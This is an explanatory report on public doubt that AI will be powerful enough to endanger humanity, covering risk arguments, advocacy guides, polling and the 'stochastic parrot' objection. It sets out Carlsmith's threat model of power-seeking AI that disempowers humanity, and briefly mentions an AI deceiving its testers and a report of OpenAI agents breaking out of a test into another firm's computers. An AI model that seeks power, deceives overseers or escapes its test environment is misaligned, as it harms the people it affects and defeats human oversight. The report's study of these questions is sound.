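# Public objections that AI will not be powerful enough to be dangerous, and how communicators have answered them

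## What is being doubted, and who answers the doubt

Existential risk from AI is the risk that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or permanently takes control of the future away from people. Public argument about it grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Many people reject the idea, and a common reason is the belief that AI will never be capable or powerful enough to threaten humanity, whatever its goals. This report calls this belief capability doubt.

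Writers define existential risk from AI differently. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) mostly reserves the term for extinction. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) also counts a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a world so dominated by AI that people can no longer make meaningful choices. The wording matters when measuring doubt, because someone can dismiss "AI will kill everyone" and still find "AI will end up in charge" easy to believe.

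### The chain

Communicators, meaning anyone who explains AI risk to non-specialists, usually present the case in four steps. AI becomes very capable, it gains power in the real world, its aims conflict with ours, and people fail to stop it. All four must happen for disaster to occur.

Published versions of the argument divide it into different steps. AISafety.info's *Intro to AI safety* has three: systems far smarter than people may arrive soon, they may end up opposed to us, and they may defeat us and take over. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* combines capability and power in a single step, in which developers build highly competent systems that "so gain the power to achieve their goals". The argument depends heavily on this inference from competence to power, and many sceptics would dispute it.

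The most careful version is older. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out six premises, each conditional on the ones before it, with 2070 as the deadline:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power (science, strategy, engineering, persuasion), that makes and carries out plans, and that understands what holding power over people would achieve.
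2. Developers have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and collectively cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
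6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith multiplied rough personal probabilities for the six premises and got about 5%, then raised the estimate to above 10% a year later. In his version, the question of whether AI could overpower everyone comes near the end, after the premises about aims. The order of the lay chain is a convenience, but it matters that the claims about capability and power are separate from the claim about aims.

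Capability doubts concern how capable and powerful AI will become, and they require no opinion about what an AI would want. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, an informal catalogue of sceptical positions, uses the name "Fizzlers" for people who think AI far beyond human ability is not coming, or not for a very long time. "How-skeptics" accept that it may come but think it could not take over the world. "Why-skeptics" accept that it could but think it would not want to. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took this last position in a 2024 newspaper interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, saying that a superintelligent system would probably care about human values. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives a more formal objection to the same step in the argument for catastrophe. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that AI agents with very different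 goals would all find power useful. Thorstad argues that its leading defences do not establish the strong version that the argument needs. Some popular objections, such as the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, could be entirely right even if the whole argument were sound.

AI might be dangerous without reaching superintelligence, meaning AI far better than any human at nearly every mental task. Cappelen and colleagues point out that millions of AIs with only human ability might be enough if they were in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons systems. Swoboda and colleagues describe how AI could help a small group of people design and make a biological weapon, even if it lacked a human's general range of abilities. The objection that "a machine will never be smarter than Einstein" therefore doesn't rule out either danger.

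### Why it matters which link a person doubts

Suppose a person gives a 10% chance that AI ever becomes very powerful, and a 50% chance of disaster if it does. Multiplying the two gives a 5% overall chance of disaster. People in the field call this figure p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

| | AI becomes very powerful | Disaster, if it does | Overall |
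|---|---|---|---|
| Starting view | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| After a strong argument about AI's aims | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| After a strong argument about capability | 80% | 50% | 40% |

The comparison somewhat favors the capability argument, because it raises the chance of very powerful AI by 70 points but the chance that such an AI would cause disaster by only 20. The capability argument still has more effect when each figure rises by 20 points. Raising the chance of very powerful AI from 10% to 30% brings the total risk to 15%, while raising the chance that it would cause disaster from 50% to 70% brings the total to 7%. Even if the communicator convinced the listener that powerful AI meant certain disaster, the total would reach only 10%, because it can't exceed the smaller of the two figures. So an hour spent explaining why an AI might have bad aims barely changes the estimate of a listener who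 doubts its capability. Likewise, another impressive demonstration would barely change the estimate of a listener who already thinks powerful AI is 90% likely but gives it a 5% chance of causing disaster.

Cappelen and colleagues do the same arithmetic with four ways humanity might survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, the AI's goals turn out to be harmless, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has a 50% chance of working when the others before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. At 90% each, it falls to one in ten thousand, and at 10% each, it rises to about 66%. A capability doubter who is 90% sure of the scientific barriers but gives the other three 50% each would put the chance of destruction at 1.25%. Persuading this person to lower the chance of harmless goals from 50% to 10% would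 raise that figure to only 2.25%.

Their time frame is a few thousand years, though, which makes confidence in scientific barriers much harder to defend. They concede that some of the usual technical doubts, such as a shortage of training data, may matter more for the next few decades than for the next few millennia. A person who says "it won't happen" may mean "not while I'm alive", which doesn't contradict a claim about the next few thousand years.

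Multiplying the probabilities models how a reasonable listener would judge the risk, but few people think in terms of two separate probabilities. A single piece of news can also change both. A report that an AI deceived its testers, for example, is evidence about both its abilities and its aims. Carlsmith warns against relying heavily on subjective numbers for loosely defined claims in a long argument. Still, writers who disagree about the size of the risk repeatedly use the same structure. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in a published set of answers to objections, also writes the risk as a product of separate probabilities, and suggests averaging over the values that experts give in a poll.

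### The 2023 statement

Most communicators have one document in common, the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. The statement is a single sentence with a list of signatures, and it offers no argument. It says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

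The statement made news because of who signed it. Signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of three leading AI companies (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic). Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, also signed, as did Bill Gates and the US congressman Ted Lieu. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff confirmed signatories by email or personal contact, and no leader of Meta had signed.

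The one-sentence CAIS statement gives limited evidence to someone who doubts AI's capabilities. It gives no probability, date or account of how AI would become powerful enough to be dangerous, but it does show that many people who build these systems for a living take the possibility seriously. Sceptics reply that company heads gain from making their products sound powerful. Swoboda and colleagues answer that the signatories also include academics, politicians and others who do not share that interest. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* records objections to the statement's comparison with war and disease.

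### The communicators and their guides

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, has volunteers in dozens of cities and publishes several guides for them. In *Core messaging and talking points*, its playbook for spokespeople, the first message is that AI is already powerful and the second is that it is improving fast. The claim that nobody knows how to make it safe comes fourth. The playbook advises speakers to avoid science fiction and begin with things listeners have already seen, such as AI that writes emails or replaces customer service staff. PauseAI evidently expected listeners to doubt that AI is powerful and wanted to address that doubt early.

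PauseAI's *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks* condenses an academic survey of scepticism into six objections with a short reply to each. Three of the six concern capability or power: that there is plenty of time, that AI cannot match human abilities, and that it will never have uncontrolled power. The replies offer little argument. To the objection about power, PauseAI answers that a single uncontrolled system could cause harm. Few sceptics would dispute that, and it falls far short of showing that a system could defeat humanity. PauseAI's guides also conflict with each other. The rebuttal page calls powerful AI "inevitable at some point", while *Communication Strategy* tells volunteers to stress uncertainty and to insist that superhuman AI is not inevitable. A volunteer could reconcile the two by saying that powerful AI will come if progress continues but can be avoided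 if governments act, but would have to work that out without help from the guides.

ControlAI, a campaign group that also lobbies politicians, publishes advice for conversations about AI risk. *Handling Common Reactions* covers three reactions: that the risk sounds like science fiction, that the world has more immediate problems, and that worrying about AI is anti-progress. It answers the science fiction objection by pointing to present-day capabilities and listing experts who wrongly dismissed computers and aeroplanes. The list shows that confident dismissals can be wrong, but not how often, since nobody compiles the ones that turned out to be correct. *Talking to friends and the public* advises the speaker to acknowledge that scepticism is reasonable and then "bridge" back to the main message. Its model reply to a sceptic relies on the fact that the heads of AI companies are worried too.

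AISafety.info, which the video maker Rob Miles started as an interactive list of questions and answers, aims to be comprehensive. It had 280 answers live when *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* was published. The project's later *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI* describes hundreds of answers, including replies to objections, and a chatbot for questions too rare to warrant their own page.

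The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) takes the bleakest view of the group. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not step in. Yet its written case, *The problem* (2025), opens with a claim about capability, that AI progress has no reason to stop at the human level. MIRI supports this with the speed of computer hardware and with the game of Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the worst professionals to never losing to the best. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, made the case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They put further answers online, chapter by chapter, for readers with a "specific question, objection, or curiosity" (*Resources for Introduction*). A critical review on Lawfare listed three questions that the book leaves open. One of them, whether a hostile AI would succeed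 in overthrowing humanity, is about capability.

Volunteers with no training in the field work alongside these organisations. In the discussion under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a mathematics teacher who helped found PauseAI Australia describes emailing and meeting politicians, and a colleague who works in IT recalls spending about six hours on a first cold email.

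### How to tell whether a mind has changed

All of these guides are based on someone's sense of what works. Checking that sense requires measurement, and each of the usual measures misses something.

In a pre/post survey, people answer the same question before and after encountering an argument. This shows whether each person's answer changed, but not what caused the change. Answering a question twice makes people think about it. Some participants give the answer they think the researcher wants, and people annoyed by the argument may leave before the second question.

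A control condition solves part of this problem. Researchers randomly assign some participants to read something irrelevant, or nothing, and compare them with those who read the argument. If average concern rises by six points among those who read the argument and by two among those who read about gardening (invented figures again), the argument's estimated effect is four points. The comparison does not fully remove the wish to please, because only one group has read a text with an obvious purpose. Researchers would also have to follow up weeks later to learn whether the effect lasted.

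An easier method is to ask people afterwards whether the argument changed their minds. Their answers are reliable only if they remember what they used to think and aren't just being polite. They might also say yes because they learned something, even if their opinion stayed the same.

When AI Impacts invited readers to rate its ten arguments, commenters on *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* discussed whether to ask for a final probability or for a likelihood ratio, the factor by which an argument multiplies the odds. The choice can change which audience looks more persuadable. An argument that doubles the odds moves one person from 5% to about 9.5% and another from 50% to about 67%. The second person's change is nearly four times as large in percentage points, although the likelihood ratio is the same for both. One commenter objected to ratios because the arguments overlap, so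 nobody can simply multiply their effects.

To find out whether an argument changed people's doubts about AI's capability, researchers also have to ask about capability separately. In the worked example, the person's overall probability of disaster rises from 5% to 7% if their probability of disaster given powerful AI rises from 50% to 70%, or if their probability of powerful AI rises from 10% to 14%. A survey that asks only for the overall probability, or only how worried people are, doesn't show which of the two changed.

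Behaviour, such as signing a petition or writing to a politician, takes effort and so is harder to fake, but the Australian volunteers found that it can differ widely from opinion. The IT worker had seen polls showing that about four in five people were concerned about AI's negatives, then met a politician's staffer who said no constituent had ever raised the subject. Conversely, a new member or signature may come from someone who doubts AI's capabilities as much as ever, since the teacher estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances about AI.

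## How many people hold the doubt, and the reasons they give

Pollsters seldom ask people whether AI will ever be capable enough to be dangerous. They usually ask how worried people are, and the answer depends on their beliefs about what AI can do, what goals it would have and how people would use it. The fullest record of sceptics' reasons dates from 2023, when the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans to explain in their own words what they thought of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI.

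### What people who rejected the statement wrote

Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 US adults through Prolific, a paid-study website, excluding anyone who had taken one of its earlier AI surveys. Respondents said how far they agreed with the statement and briefly explained why. Just under a third (31.2%) disagreed. One researcher sorted 342 of their explanations into themes, and a second reviewed the sorting. An explanation could count towards several themes. The researchers went by what people wrote, so they would not have counted "AI is nothing to worry about" as a denial that AI could cause extinction.

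| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no body | 0.6% |

The statement's wording probably encouraged the most common reply, that other priorities mattered more. Many people objected to its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, or said that climate change was more pressing. The age of the sample probably mattered too. The median age of those who disagreed was 30, and the younger half mentioned other priorities more often than the older half (43.3% against 27.8%). The reasons might have ranked differently if an older sample had read a statement without the comparison.

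Three of the themes concern what AI can do: it isn't a threat yet, it can't cause harm, and it has no body. One person thought AI might deserve this level of concern "in a few years, but currently it's just taking information and rewriting it". Another couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably and concluded that the danger was a long way off. A third remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years had passed. Only two people mentioned the lack of a body.

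The three themes add up to 27.2% of those who disagreed, or about 93 people, which is roughly 8% of everyone surveyed. This is an upper limit, because people who mentioned two of the themes are counted twice. The lower limit is the 21.6% who said "not yet", so somewhere between 74 and 93 people gave at least one of these reasons.

The number of people who volunteered such a reason may differ a good deal from the number who held the belief. Some of those who wrote "not yet" expected AI to become dangerous eventually, so they were not capability doubters in the full sense. The coders filed "AI will always rely on humans" under human control, although it is just as much a claim about the limits of AI's power. The many people who flatly denied that AI would cause extinction may also have been thinking of its abilities. Counting everyone in the human control and flat denial groups would raise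 the total to at most 59% of those who disagreed, or just under a fifth of the sample. That total still leaves out people who agreed with the statement but doubted that AI would get very far, because Rethink Priorities did not code their comments.

The "not capable" theme also includes different kinds of doubt. Several of these people wrote that AI has no consciousness or emotions, and one concluded that it would therefore have no reason to take over, which is a doubt about motive rather than capability. A communicator would not address that doubt by listing AI's achievements.

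Rethink Priorities noted that many people treated AI's present weakness as reason enough not to worry about it now. That conclusion follows only if AI will stay weak for a long time, or if people could deal with the danger quickly once it appeared. A few respondents gave a timescale (one said "years, decades, if not a century off"), but most left these assumptions unstated, so it is hard to tell whether they had considered them.

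People may also be wrong about their own reasons. Rethink Priorities warns that the explanations people give can be rationalisations of views they reached on other grounds. Someone who finds the idea silly might think of Siri's mistakes only when asked for a reason, and better dictation wouldn't change their mind. Others may have several reasons, each sufficient on its own, so rebutting one wouldn't change their conclusion. The percentages are therefore a fair guide to which objections a communicator will hear, but a much weaker one to which answers would persuade people.

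### Whether people expect AI to surpass humans

YouGov (2025) came close to asking about capability doubt directly in a survey for Yahoo. Between 23 and 27 October 2025, it asked 1,770 US adults how likely five predictions were to come true at some point. 61% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence".

YouGov's figure is about seven times the share who volunteered a capability reason in Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey. The two surveys used different samples in different years, but most of the gap probably comes from how they asked. Rethink Priorities counted only people who rejected the statement and then gave the reason unprompted, while YouGov asked everyone whether the idea sounded likely.

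The 61% figure isn't very firm, however. Only 22% chose "very likely". The prediction also makes two claims at once, and some people may have been agreeing mainly that AI will continue to improve. Above all, majorities rated every one of the five predictions as likely, including some that sit badly together:

- 64% thought AI would be able to perform any intellectual task a human can.
- 63% thought it would become so advanced that humans couldn't control it.
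- 60% thought it would help solve problems like curing cancer and stopping climate change.
- 53% thought it would destroy humanity.

Many respondents were probably calling anything that sounded plausible "somewhat likely". On the second prediction, 36% thought it unlikely that AI would ever match people at every intellectual task. The share of adults in the survey who doubt AI's capability is therefore 36% or 61%, depending on whether the doubt is about equalling humans or surpassing them.

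Answers to questions about AI's present abilities are just as sensitive to wording. YouGov's *More expect AI to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) reports a poll for The Economist from 29 May to 1 June 2026, in which 43% said that AI's thinking and reasoning were worse than humans', 21% about the same and 17% better. Seven weeks later YouGov asked 1,110 adult citizens to compare AI with "the average person", and 29% said worse, 25% about the same and 33% better, according to its *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*. Some people may have changed their minds between the polls, but more likely "humans" made people think of humanity at its best, which is a higher standard than "the average person".

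The July poll gives other reasons to be cautious about such answers. Respondents rated AI's thinking above an average college professor's by one point and above an average person's by four, as if professors and average people thought about equally well. They also said by 52% to 19% that AI thinks better than Donald Trump, and by 51% to 17% that it thinks better than Joe Biden. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to rank AI above Trump. Some of these answers presumably express opinions of the politician and have little to do with AI.

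Questions about particular kinds of work produce a clearer pattern. In the July poll, more people thought AI better than humans at answering factual questions than thought it worse (44% to 18%). The balance was reversed for questions needing creativity (25% to 37%), and complex reasoning fell in between (33% to 28%). Those who used AI a lot rated it higher on all three. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence*, a separate survey, compared AI with professionals in various jobs. For translation, 42% thought AI better and 22% worse, but the figures were 16% and 54% for driving, 11% and 58% for therapy, and 24% and 39% for scientific research. Most accounts of catastrophe do not depend on AI being a good therapist, but doubts about its research ability matter for the argument about risk, because skill at research is one of the abilities that could give an AI power.

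Another form of the doubt is that AI is overhyped. The closest finding in YouGov's *Most Americans say AI will reduce number of jobs in US* (2026) is that a majority thought companies were investing too much in AI. That is weak evidence, because a person might object to the spending either because they think AI is useless or because they think it is dangerous. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* provides better evidence, from a poll of 1,004 registered voters conducted from 28 February to 2 March 2026. Only 12% thought AI would change the way people live "not much" or "not at all" in the next few years, while 53% expected it to change life a lot. In a May 2026 poll reported by Çelebi (2026) in *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly*, 51% said the technology was moving faster than they had expected. The belief that AI will have little effect is therefore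 rare, at least in the United States, and much less common than the belief that it will not surpass people.

### Worry in the polls of 2026

The main autumn polls of 2026 came out during a run of alarming news, which may partly explain the high levels of worry in them. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* mentions OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken out of a test and into another firm's computers, and an Anthropic researcher's resignation over the danger of extinction. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll it reports, 69% of 1,277 adults said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown.

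Public First questioned 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), another national survey of adults, came two weeks later. ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos followed in October with a poll that The Pulse of NH covered in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The table compares their questions about catastrophe with three earlier ones.

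| Poll | Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo | October 2025 | How likely is it that AI will destroy humanity? | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| Fox News | February–March 2026 | How concerned are you that AI will eventually take control of humans? | 52% extremely or very concerned |
| YouGov for The Economist | May–June 2026 | Will everyone on Earth die if anybody builds superintelligence? | 22% agree, 50% disagree |
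| Public First, in The Express Tribune | September 2026 | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | October 2026 | How great is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | 33% high |

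The results range from 22% to 73%, and much of that spread comes from the wording. The lowest figure is for a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky that allows for no uncertainty, so even someone who thought extinction 60% likely should disagree with it. The highest is for concern about something that "could potentially" happen, and people might be concerned even if they thought the chance was very small.

The three autumn polls give much closer results if we count only the strongest answers. In the Politico poll, 17% called the destruction of humanity almost certain and 20% called the risk significant, for a total of 37%. Quinnipiac found 38% very concerned, and in the October poll 33% saw a high risk. So a little over a third of Americans seem to have held the worry strongly in autumn 2026, while a larger number held it more mildly. Even those who worry strongly about extinction may fear other harms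 more. In the October poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs.

None of these questions measures doubt about AI's abilities. But only 25% of Quinnipiac's respondents were unconcerned about human survival, so at most 25% could be free of that worry because they doubt AI's abilities. If the share who think AI will never surpass humans is still anywhere near the 61% of October 2025, more than half of those people must be at least somewhat concerned.

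### How one person can doubt and worry

In the October 2025 survey, 61% of respondents thought AI would probably never surpass human intelligence, and 53% thought it would probably destroy humanity. Those figures add up to 114%, so at least 14% of respondents must have given both answers. By the same arithmetic, at least 24% thought that AI would probably never surpass human intelligence and also that it would become too advanced for people to control.

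Fear of what other people will do with AI explains part of this. When a Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a similar pattern in YouGov's poll of 2,051 adults for CBS on 16–18 September. Most people worried that AI would harm people on its own, and even more worried that people would use it to do so. A fraudster or terrorist doesn't need AI that is smarter than humans, so someone can be certain that AI will never outthink humanity and still fear what people will do with it.

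In *AI can do a lot of things*, an Android Central column about the October 2025 survey, the technology columnist Jerry Hildenbrand, for example, insists that "machinery is not intelligent" and that the programmers do all the thinking. Yet he writes that he would have answered mostly as the majority did, and that AI could lead humanity towards extinction. He has in mind scammers and propagandists using AI to fill the internet with convincing nonsense until society breaks down. This worry doesn't depend on AI being truly intelligent, so a communicator wouldn't address it by trying to prove to him that AI is.

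People can also worry about things they consider unlikely. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 20% chance of ever surpassing human intelligence, and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. This person would truthfully tell a pollster that AI will probably never surpass human intelligence. Their estimates still imply a 10% chance of catastrophe, which many people would call a moderate risk.

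Others may mean something different by intelligence. In the poll for The Economist, 83% agreed with a statement adapted from Pope Leo XIV that AI can't know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. Someone who considers that kind of understanding the highest part of human intelligence could deny that a machine will ever surpass human intelligence, yet expect it to beat people at strategy, engineering and war. People can also consistently believe that AI is behind humans now but catching up. In the same poll, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly, while 43% thought it still reasoned worse than humans.

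Some people in the overlap, though, have probably never thought about whether their answers fit together. In the Fox News poll, among households with incomes below $50,000, 61% said AI was not very or not at all useful in their daily lives, and 59% were extremely or very concerned that it would take control of humans. At least a fifth of that group must have said both. They might have good reasons, such as finding chatbots useless for their own work but having read about what newer systems can do. Or they might have a low opinion of AI and so pick the negative answer to every question about it. Poll answers don't show which explanation applies, because interviewers don't ask people how their answers fit together.

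### A survey in parks and on doorsteps

An independent researcher, with help from two friends, interviewed 101 people in person in New York and New Jersey, about half by ringing doorbells and the rest in parks and on the street. Around ten interviews were in Spanish. The interviewers described superhuman AI as something some companies are trying to build that would be "far smarter than any human at nearly everything", and asked whether anyone should develop it. Only people who said yes then heard options for how quickly and under what rules to develop it. Of the 96 who gave an opinion, two wanted development under current regulations or as fast as possible.

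The answers differed from those in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In that poll, 64% wanted an immediate pause until developers could prove the technology safe. The researcher considered whether the two-step format had caused the difference but thought it unlikely, because the great majority of those who favoured development still wanted serious regulation. Both surveys point in the same direction, but both used questions written by people who wanted the public to take the risk seriously.

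The in-person survey had many other possible sources of bias, most of which the researcher disclosed. The interviewers did not visit apartment buildings, and on weekdays they mostly worked between 3:30 and 7 p.m. They found that reading out a full list of answers confused people, so they usually let the person talk and then offered the two or three closest options. When somebody rambled or refused to choose, the interviewer often picked the answer that seemed to fit best. A question about voting for politicians who support limits on developing more powerful AI was so confusing that some people who hated AI said they would be less likely to vote for such a politician. Some people had never heard of AI, so they relied mostly on the interviewer's explanation, which mentioned ChatGPT, self-driving cars and Siri.

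In conversation, a couple of the 101 people refused to say whether anyone should develop superhuman AI, because they thought it impossible and wouldn't consider it even hypothetically. A fixed list of answers would have hidden this reason. The percentages cover only people with an opinion, so they leave these people out. Surveys about superhuman AI may therefore slightly undercount the firmest capability doubters and slightly overstate the share of people who oppose building it. The effect here was small because so few people refused.

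Some people said they were more excited than concerned about AI. The researcher had the impression that many of them were excited because they didn't believe superhuman AI was possible and expected AI to remain a useful tool. When the interviewer asked them to suppose that superhuman AI was possible, they worried about it or didn't want anyone to build it.

This impression comes from a small number of doorstep conversations, and the researcher did not count how many people fitted the description. Some people may also have agreed that the hypothetical was frightening only to be polite to a stranger. But if the impression is right, some people who doubt AI's capabilities already accept that superhuman AI would be dangerous, and disagree with people who worry about it only about whether it can exist.

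## The objection that AI only predicts words and cannot think

The person who told Rethink Priorities that AI was "just taking information and rewriting it" gave a short version of an argument that linguists and philosophers have made at length. ChatGPT and its rivals run on language models, which are programs trained to continue text. Critics say such a program can only recombine what people have already written. They argue that it will never rival humanity, however fluent it becomes, because it doesn't know what words mean and has no feelings or desires.

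### The argument as its defenders make it

Versions of this argument are older than electronic computers. In 1842 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing (1950) proposed judging machines by how well they hold a conversation. In the same essay, he replied to Lovelace that machines often surprised him, though he expected critics to say that the surprise came from his own mind. His better reply was that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't come from what others had taught them.

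The philosopher John Searle published the best-known modern version of this objection, the Chinese room, in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and the man follows the rulebook to work out which symbols to copy and pass back. The people outside take him for a fluent speaker, but he understands nothing. Searle concluded that a computer, which also manipulates symbols by rule, understands nothing either. Critics answer that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese. Either way, Searle assumes that the answers are excellent, so his argument doesn't support doubts about what AI will be able to do.

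The title of a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, gave the objection its slogan. They argued that language pairs forms with meanings, but a language model's training data contains only the forms. People communicate by tracking what the other person believes and intends, which they said a language model has never had the chance to learn. In their view, its output seems coherent because readers can't help looking for an intention behind words. They described the model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probability and "without any reference to meaning". They attributed high scores on tests of language understanding to models exploiting accidental clues in the questions. This is a claim about ability as well as about minds, because a system that depends on such clues should fail without them.

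Bender and Hanna made the argument political in *The AI Con* (2025). They call "AI" a marketing term for unrelated technologies, and p(doom) a number based on fantasy. In their view, talk of doom makes the companies look powerful and distracts from people the technology already harms, such as those police wrongly arrested because of faulty facial recognition. Still, a company can profit from exaggerating a product that is also dangerous. Bender had not changed her mind by November 2026. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she says that there is no mind behind the text and that the machine remixes words.

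### What the training consists of

A language model works with tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. In the first stage of training, the network receives a passage with the continuation hidden and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The essay *In defense of stochastic parrots* uses the example "Four score and", where the hidden word is "seven". The training program compares the network's prediction with the real token and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the real one more probable next time. The program repeats this across a large part of the internet. To write, the software runs the finished model to get probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

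A model that has had only this first stage is not much like a chatbot. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, an old model of this kind. The model continued with invented history about a president who resigned under fire, since questions on the web are often not followed by answers.

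Developers then train the model on examples of instructions that someone has followed properly. Next they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kind more probable. The score can come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests or a mathematical answer is correct. Training with such a check can reward any answer that passes, including a solution nobody has ever written down, whereas in the first stage the target is always something a person wrote.

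Piper concludes that today's chatbots are not next-word predictors. One of her readers replied that they still are, because later training only shifts the probabilities and nearly all the model's information comes from the first stage of training. The reader is right that the model still produces one token at a time, but the form of the output is little evidence of how much work goes into choosing each token.

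To continue the text "4,817 × 392 =" correctly, a model must produce 1,888,264. There are more than eight million ways to multiply a four-digit number by a three-digit one, and most of them have probably never appeared on a web page. A model can predict such answers reliably only if it multiplies internally. Training doesn't guarantee that a network will develop a mechanism for this, and weak models get these problems wrong, but training does reward any mechanism that helps.

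The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander makes the same point with evolution in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). Evolution selected people for surviving and reproducing, but someone doing algebra isn't thinking about reproduction. He also describes a study in which Anthropic researchers looked inside the company's model Claude to see how it predicts where a line of text will break. They found that the network tracks how far along the line it is, represents this as a position on a spiral in six dimensions, and compares it with the width of the line by a kind of rotation. The network is still predicting the next token, but the mechanism resembles measurement more than a list of which words tend to follow which. The study is better evidence than the comparison with evolution, which only shows that a simple goal can produce a complicated ability,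 but it covers a very small skill.

Later training is also a problem for the theory behind the parrot paper. Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, traces that theory to an earlier paper by Bender and the linguist Alexander Koller. They imagined an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages, but can't help when an islander asks how to build a coconut catapult. Gyges answers that models trained only on text do explain how to build such things. He adds that Bender and Koller accepted that code accompanied by tests would give a learner "partial grounding", meaning some connection between symbols and what they refer to. Developers now train models on huge numbers of such tests, and on images. A defender could still say that describing a catapult is different from knowing what a coconut is, but that is a dispute about what "knowing" means, and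 the islander would still get usable instructions.

### Feeling, understanding and doing

"AI can't think" can mean that AI is not conscious, that it doesn't understand, or that it can't do the task. Many people switch between these meanings without noticing, because consciousness, understanding and ability usually go together in humans. A person who can write a sound legal judgment is conscious and understands some law. But a machine can do a task without being conscious or understanding it, as a pocket calculator does with long division.

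*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults, chosen to represent the country, and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. Most of the researchers did not think so for any ability on the survey's list. Among the public, 59% agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 14% disagreed. Among the researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed.

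In 1950, Turing collected examples of the claim that no machine would ever do some particular thing. His list included being kind, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing "something really new". He suspected that many of these claims were really about consciousness. Only some of these abilities affect how powerful a machine would be. It wouldn't need to enjoy strawberries, but it would be a poor scientist or strategist if it couldn't do anything new.

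Communicators usually answer that danger depends on what a system can do, not on what it feels. PauseAI states in its list of rebuttals that AI does not need consciousness or emotions to pose risks. A virus is dangerous without either, and chess programs beat every human player without emotions. A sceptic can accept this answer and still agree with everything Searle argued. It also avoids a debate about consciousness that the communicator cannot settle.

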